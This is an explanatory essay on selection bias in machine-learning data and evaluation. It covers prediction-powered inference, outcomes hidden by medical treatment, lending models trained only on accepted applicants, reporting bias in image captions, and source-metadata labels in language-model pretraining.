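*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original method assumes outcomes are missing completely at random. If that holds, poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The method treats every case as equally likely to have its outcome observed, so it is not doubly robust when that chance varies. Newer versions model that chance from the recorded inputs.

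Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 7,000 are good. An automatic grader passes all the good answers and 1,000 of the 3,000 bad ones, so its pass rate is 80%. If people grade a random sample of all the answers, they will find that about 10% of the sample are bad answers that the grader passed. Subtracting this from 80% gives an estimate of about 70%, which matches the true share of good answers.

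But suppose people mostly grade answers that users complained about, so they grade 2% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. That gives 140 good answers and 300 bad ones, of which 100 wrongly received an automatic pass. The correction is 100 / 440, or 22.7 percentage points, and the estimate falls to 57.3%. Its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 61% and excludes the true 70%. Using the human grades alone would give an even worse estimate of 32%. An evaluator who knew the two grading rates could correct the estimate. Because 10% of bad answers were graded, each of the 100 wrong passes would represent ten answers, or 1,000 in all, and the correction would return to 10 points.

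Song and colleagues tested this kind of selection on 46,418 housing records with predictions from satellite images. They estimated how house prices related to income, night-time lights and road length. When they revealed 1,000 prices at random, the standard method had almost no bias and gave narrower intervals than using those prices alone. They then made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a recorded price. All five prediction-powered methods they tried were biased, as was ordinary regression on the recorded prices. The bias generally grew as the selection got stronger.

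Reusing data caused a different error. Song and colleagues trained a predictor on 1,000 outside records and the same 1,000 records they used for the correction. The nominal 90% intervals for the effect of income then contained the true value only 51% of the time. When they trained the predictor on the outside records alone, the intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

Evaluators can also introduce selection by accepting automatic labels that look reliable and sending only the rest to people. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tried this when estimating total dollar amounts from administrative texts. In one setting, the rule accepted 98% of the labels, with an error of 2.6%. The nominal 95% interval contained the true total at most 8% of the time, and not at all when people read 75 or more texts. The interval allowed for sampling error in the texts sent to people but not for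 errors in the accepted labels, so reading more texts narrowed it around a total that was still wrong.

### When treatment erases the outcome

Some medical decisions make the outcome impossible to observe. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect no recovery, and the patient dies, nobody can learn whether the patient would have woken up. Counting every such death as a failure to recover would teach a model to predict when doctors withdraw treatment.

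In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients whose hearts had stopped. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered. The other 1,429 had their treatment limited or suffered another fatal complication, so it was unknown whether they could have recovered. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

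Shen and colleagues evaluate the two groups separately. For known outcomes, they use AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who recovered above one who did not, and the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For hidden outcomes, they measure the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate:

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
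|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Decision trees, with expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three neural networks have about the same AUROC but give very different probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every probability by ten would not change it. Doctors deciding whether to continue treatment need the probability itself, so AUROC alone is not enough to compare the networks.

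The aligned networks agreed more closely with the experts but predicted the known outcomes much less accurately. A model that gave every patient with a known outcome a 68% chance of recovery, the actual share, would have a Brier score of about 0.218, and both aligned networks scored worse. This was partly because their training also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly, which lowered the predicted chance of recovery for everyone.

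Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as imperfect evidence of expert belief, not as outcomes, and the experts may share the pessimism that led the treating doctors to stop. A gap of 0.41 could mean that the model expects too many recoveries because it learned from patients who mostly recovered, that the experts expect too few, or both. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Reporting the two groups separately at least keeps good results on patients with known outcomes from hiding the disagreement about the others.

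### A model that selects its own future data

Once a bank uses a model to approve loans, the model becomes part of the selection rule, and its next version learns from the borrowers it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this together with performative effects, which are changes in people's behaviour in response to a model. Earlier theory showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough, assuming the bank sees everyone's outcome. The paper shows that this result can fail badly when the bank sees only accepted applicants' outcomes.

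In their example, nobody's behaviour changes at all. Each applicant has a single input x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The model has one setting, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B. It predicts that an applicant repays with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

and the bank accepts everyone for whom θx is at least zero. With everyone's outcomes, the average loss is

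0.9 × ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × ln(1 + e^(−θ))

Raising θ improves the predictions for the 10% and worsens them for the 90%, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where every prediction is 50%.

Suppose the bank starts with a slightly positive θ, such as 0.01. It accepts only applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay. The loss on these borrowers is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so the next round of training sets θ to its maximum, B. If B = 5, the new model gives the accepted group a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected group a 0.7% chance, even though everyone in both groups would repay.

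Testing only on accepted applicants would make this look like a success. The average loss is 0.007 for accepted applicants but 4.5 for all applicants, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. The example depends on a very restricted model, because a model that could adjust its overall repayment rate could learn that everyone repays. It still proves that retraining on accepted cases can end as far from the full-data answer as the model allows in a single step.

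Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on recorded outcomes for accepted loan applicants and using a pessimistic loss for rejected ones, based on a range for each applicant's chance of repaying. They prove a limit on how far each retraining step can be from the step the bank would take if it had everyone's outcomes. For a standard linear classifier, this limit is proportional to the average width of the ranges, where accepted applicants count as having zero width. In a lending simulation, the method closely matched retraining with complete outcomes.

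The method works well in the small example even if the range for every rejected applicant is 0 to 100%. Retraining gives θ = 0.105 instead of 5, with predictions of 53% and 47%. But θ is still positive, so the bank still rejects everyone with x = −1. It won't learn that they would repay unless it sometimes accepts applicants its rule would reject.

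## Using knowledge of how text and captions were produced

Language models learn mostly from web pages, and many models that work with images learn from the captions people put beside photographs. Nobody records what people decided not to write, the way a bank can record the applicants it rejects, and no sampling plan gives the chance that a fact would be written down. But developers know something about why people write, which helps them predict what is missing. They also usually know which website a text came from, which can help a model distinguish different kinds of text.

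### Why people leave out the obvious

The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", although everyone breathes and very few people kill. This is an example of reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people mention them. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained on such text wrongly learned that murder is more likely than breathing.

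The number of times a kind of event is mentioned depends on how many such events happen and how often each one is written about. A town of 50,000 people takes about a billion breaths a day. If one murder leads to 50 sentences and a billion breaths lead to one, murder is mentioned 50 times as often as breathing. Dividing by the rate of mentions per event would correct this, as importance weights do, but nobody knows those rates. Counting facts that appear once can't reveal the ones that nobody wrote down.

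Captions have the same problem. Kamath and colleagues note that people are more likely to caption a photograph "at the game today!" than to write that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. They used theories of conversation, mainly that of the philosopher Paul Grice, to predict what captions would omit. Grice argued that people try to say as much as the listener needs and no more, to stay relevant and clear, and to avoid claims they lack evidence for. This suggests four gaps:

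- **Spatial relations.** People write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog". The longer version gives one animal undue importance, and "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's.
- **Counts.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats", and readers seldom care about the exact number.
- **Negation.** Nobody looking at a cat and a dog writes that there are no parrots.
- **Time.** A caption for a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall afterwards, because readers already know.

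People leave out "left of" whichever side the cat is on, so these omissions are not evidence about the picture the way a rejection was evidence about a proposal.

### How rare the missing information is

To check the predictions, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions and training text for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they read 100 examples of each type from each collection and estimated how often the words described something visible in the image:

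| Collection | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data of Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are models that answer questions about images. The estimates are rough, partly because the search covered only four spatial phrases. It left out "on", which nearly always appeared in phrases like "on sale".

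Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why even two million captions, about 0.1% of two billion, may not be enough to learn from. Common visual words are far more frequent ("black" alone is in 3.2% of LAION captions), and they are easier to learn. For example, black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, while scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" look very different.

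The training method can also make the few useful captions ineffective. CLIP, a widely used type of model, learns to match each image in a batch with its own caption. If only one image in the batch shows a cat and a dog, the words "cat" and "dog" are enough to match it with its caption, and learning what "left of" means doesn't help.

### What the models could not do

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks to test these skills:

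- The spatial test has 412 photographs of two household objects, with a choice between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of".
- The counting test has 507 images of two to ten objects.
- The negation test has 800 images and asks which of four attributes an object does not have.
- The time test has 200 images and asks whether each shows the moment before or after an event.

They tested open versions of CLIP in five sizes, plus one trained with translated captions, and two versions each of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. They also tested models with partly or wholly undisclosed training data, including versions of Qwen-VL, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Some of the results, in per cent correct, were:

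| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

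The ten models with open training data scored an average of 54 points below people, but the gap was much larger for the six CLIP models (64 points) than for the four LLaVA and Molmo models (40 points).

CLIP scores well below chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". Suppose a photograph shows a table that is red, round and wooden but not wet, and the four options are "not red", "not round", "not wooden" and "not wet". A model that ignores "not" picks the option whose attribute best fits the picture, so it chooses one of the first three, which are all wrong. It can answer correctly only if it doesn't recognise the attributes in the picture.

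Training on more captions didn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models of various sizes, trained on collections of 80 million to two billion images. Ordinary image recognition improves steeply with scale, but results on the spatial and time tests didn't improve. Counting improved so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing, and the error rate on negation stayed near 87%.

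Adding captions translated from other languages raised a small CLIP model's negation score from 11.5% to 15.5% but lowered its other three scores. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim because it comes from one model and the translated captions may have differed in other ways.

The scaling results are good evidence that CLIP does not learn these skills from more captions of the same kind, but they are weaker evidence about other models. Qwen2-VL nearly solved the spatial test with only seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its training data and design both differ from CLIP's, so the comparison can't show which accounts for its better result.

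### Asking people for what they omit

If captions lack counts because nobody asked for them, a developer can ask. Kamath and colleagues gave paid workers the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three were adapted from the instructions behind COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection used to train Molmo. The fourth, which they wrote themselves, asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind:

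| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New (asks for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Asking workers for counts and positions produced more of both but almost nothing about time. Requiring longer captions was not a substitute for specific requests, since when workers had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, 20% of the captions had spatial relations and 50% had counts, but none had negation or time. All the workers described the same photographs, so the instructions are the likely cause of the large differences. The study is therefore a direct test of the selection rule, which is rare for data of this kind.

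It is less clear whether such captions would make a better model. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect them on a large scale, so they approximated the effect with existing data. They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions written under their instructions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of further training on ordinary LLaVA data, of which 6.9% involved counting. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 images. This suggests that more counting data helps a little, but the extra examples came from an existing set of counting questions, so the experiment did not test captions written under the new instructions.

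A developer might also ask a language model to write the captions, but if the model can't reliably extract the requested information, the captions will contain errors where they would otherwise have had gaps. For example, GPT-4 generated much of LLaVA-1.5's training data under instructions to mention counts and positions, and many of its statements were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

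### How newer models do

By late 2026 the best models had largely solved the simple spatial test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 960 two-choice questions from ten image benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made no errors on 96 questions from the benchmark behind the spatial test. Over all ten benchmarks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for people who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. CLIP and similar models scored only 57% to 64%, where guessing would score 50%.

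Kang and colleagues also found that one of CLIP's image encoders, which turn images into numbers, scored 60.0% with CLIP's usual matching method. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which passes the same encoder's output and the question to a language model, scored 72.1%. The two also differ in training, but the result suggests that captions aren't the only cause of CLIP's errors.

Negation remains hard for CLIP-type models. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that three of them scored 26% to 35% on multiple-choice questions with negated captions. Training designed for negation raised the scores to between 36% and 41%.

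Results for counting depend heavily on the test. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), every model was near perfect with up to four dots. GPT-5 mini stayed at about 80% accuracy or better with up to seven dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so with up to about 150. But *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes four counting tasks, such as counting connected regions, on which the best of six leading models solved 3 of 20 problems and people solved about 19. On the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, by Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, found the answer within three attempts only 27.5% of the time. That figure is low partly because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably.

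Models have improved on spatial questions, so the gap Kamath and colleagues measured was not permanent. It is unclear whether scale closed it, because developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data and may have collected examples of exactly these skills. The remaining counting failures probably have causes besides captions, since a model that can count 150 dots has learned something about counting.

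### Giving the model the source of each text

Even when people do write something down, its meaning can depend on where they wrote it. A joke about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and an encyclopedia article about him may both appear in a training set, with nothing to mark one as a joke. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, proposed a simple remedy called MeCo:

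1. For the first 90% of training, put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model can use the name to predict the document, but training does not reward it for predicting the name itself.
2. For the last 10%, train on documents without the names, so that the model also works when users don't supply one.

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. MeCo averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data. The method also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The second step was essential, because a model trained only on text with names scored just 50.3% when tested without them.

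The website names don't have to be meaningful. Replacing each name with a random code gave the same 56.7%, while keeping only the ending, such as "org", gave 56.2%. The benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model which documents come from the same source. Anonymous codes for annotators or hospitals can be useful for the same reason.

Giving a trained model a website's name can also change its output. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no name, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's name also made the model's text less toxic.

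### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several labels using models with 1.5 billion parameters. A model trained with the full web address in front of each document performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Labels for the document's quality or its topic and format did not speed up training. Fan and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training. When they tried MeCo's two steps, they found no gain over ordinary training, perhaps because their data, model and tests differed from MeCo's.

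*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) changed the conclusion about quality and topics. The original quality label had only three levels, because the dataset already excluded documents with low scores. With scores in steps of a tenth, the model again matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion. With detailed topic labels, which a language model wrote freely, it took 80 billion. The earlier labels had therefore been too coarse. Combining the web address with the detailed quality score sped up early training but gave no lasting benefit.

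These gains are small in absolute terms. At the end of training, the average scores in *Beyond URLs* were 46.7% without labels, 47.7% with web addresses and 47.3% with either of the detailed labels. A lower training loss does not prove that a label helps, because the end of a web address often summarises the page and the model can predict some words by copying them from the address.

Developers have begun to use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released language model whose developers put the content type, language, subject area and source in front of its training documents.

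### Why labels can hurt with short prompts

A model trained with source labels usually has to work without them, so it must infer the source from the prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) stud ​ies this with artificial languages, where the process that produced each sentence is known exactly.

A grammar generated each sentence from a single symbol by replacing every symbol with two or three others, five times in a row. Each step had two possible sets of rules, which makes 2^5 = 32 grammars. The labels identified the rule sets for none, one, three or all five of the steps. In the labelled training sets, half the sentences had these labels and half had blanks instead.

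For the test, each model received the start of a sentence without labels and had to complete it. The table shows the share of results that were grammatical:

| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | One step labelled | Three steps labelled | All five steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
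| 50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

With five symbols, detailed labels reduced accuracy from 0.81 to almost zero. With 25 or more, the labelled models did about as well as the unlabelled one or slightly better.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ_source P(continuation | prompt, source) × P(source | prompt)

Labels make the first factor easier to learn, because the model can learn about each source separately. But a model that often receives the source as a label is trained less on inferring it, so it learns the second factor less well.

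Suppose half of the training text is recipes and half is laboratory notes, and the prompt comes from a recipe. A model trained without labels assigns a probability of 0.95 to the prompt being from a recipe. It assigns the right continuation a probability of 0.80 if the text is a recipe and 0.05 if it is a laboratory note. Its overall probability for that continuation is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76.

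A model trained with labels predicts recipes better and would assign 0.90. If the prompt is too short to identify the source, the model's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.48. If a longer prompt raises the probability of the correct source to 95%, the overall probability is 0.86, which is better than the first model's.

Higuchi and colleagues tested the explanation by training simple classifiers to read the rule sets from each network's internal activity. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on the networks trained with three or five labels. The gap had largely disappeared after 50 symbols.

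The average next-symbol loss was almost identical for all four models, even early in the sentence, although a model that is worse at inferring the grammar should also be worse at predicting the next symbol. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the gain in one factor offsets the loss in the other. This explanation is probably incomplete, because it would be surprising if the two cancelled so exactly at every position.

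The effect is milder in tests on real text. In the comparison by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, the model trained with web addresses scored 47.8% when each question followed five worked examples, against 46.7% for ordinary training. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Short prompts removed most of the benefit but did not cause a collapse, possibly because a few words of real text reveal more about their source than five artificial symbols do. Developers who use labels should still test short prompts separately, or supply a label in use.

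### What a source label cannot add

Labels that are too coarse to speed up training can still control a model's output. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi strengthened the effect of a label by giving each possible next word the weight

P(word | no label) × (P(word | label) / P(word | no label))^γ

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the label, and a higher γ exaggerates the label's influence. If a label raises a word's probability from 2% to 6%, γ = 1.5 gives the word a weight of 0.02 × 3^1.5, or about 0.10, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. On 50 health prompts, a topic label with γ = 1.5 raised GPT-4o's average rating from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10.

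But the label selects a kind of text, whether or not the text is true. Given the address of a medical news site as the label, a model continued "Paris is known for" with a list that included the discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto. With fashion as the label and γ = 4, another model wrote that Julius Caesar's killers objected to his jewellery.

A label also can't provide information that no source recorded. Suppose a training set contains captions from estate agents and newspapers, and 5% of the estate agents' captions describe where one room is in relation to another, while none of the newspapers' do. With source labels, a model can learn that such descriptions come from estate agents and produce them when given that label. But if neither source ever gives the number of windows, the probability that a caption includes it is zero for both sources and for any mixture of them.

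To fill that gap, the developer would have to pay people to count windows or find another source that records the number. Labeling the new captions too could let the model learn to count windows from them without also learning that newspapers usually mention the number.
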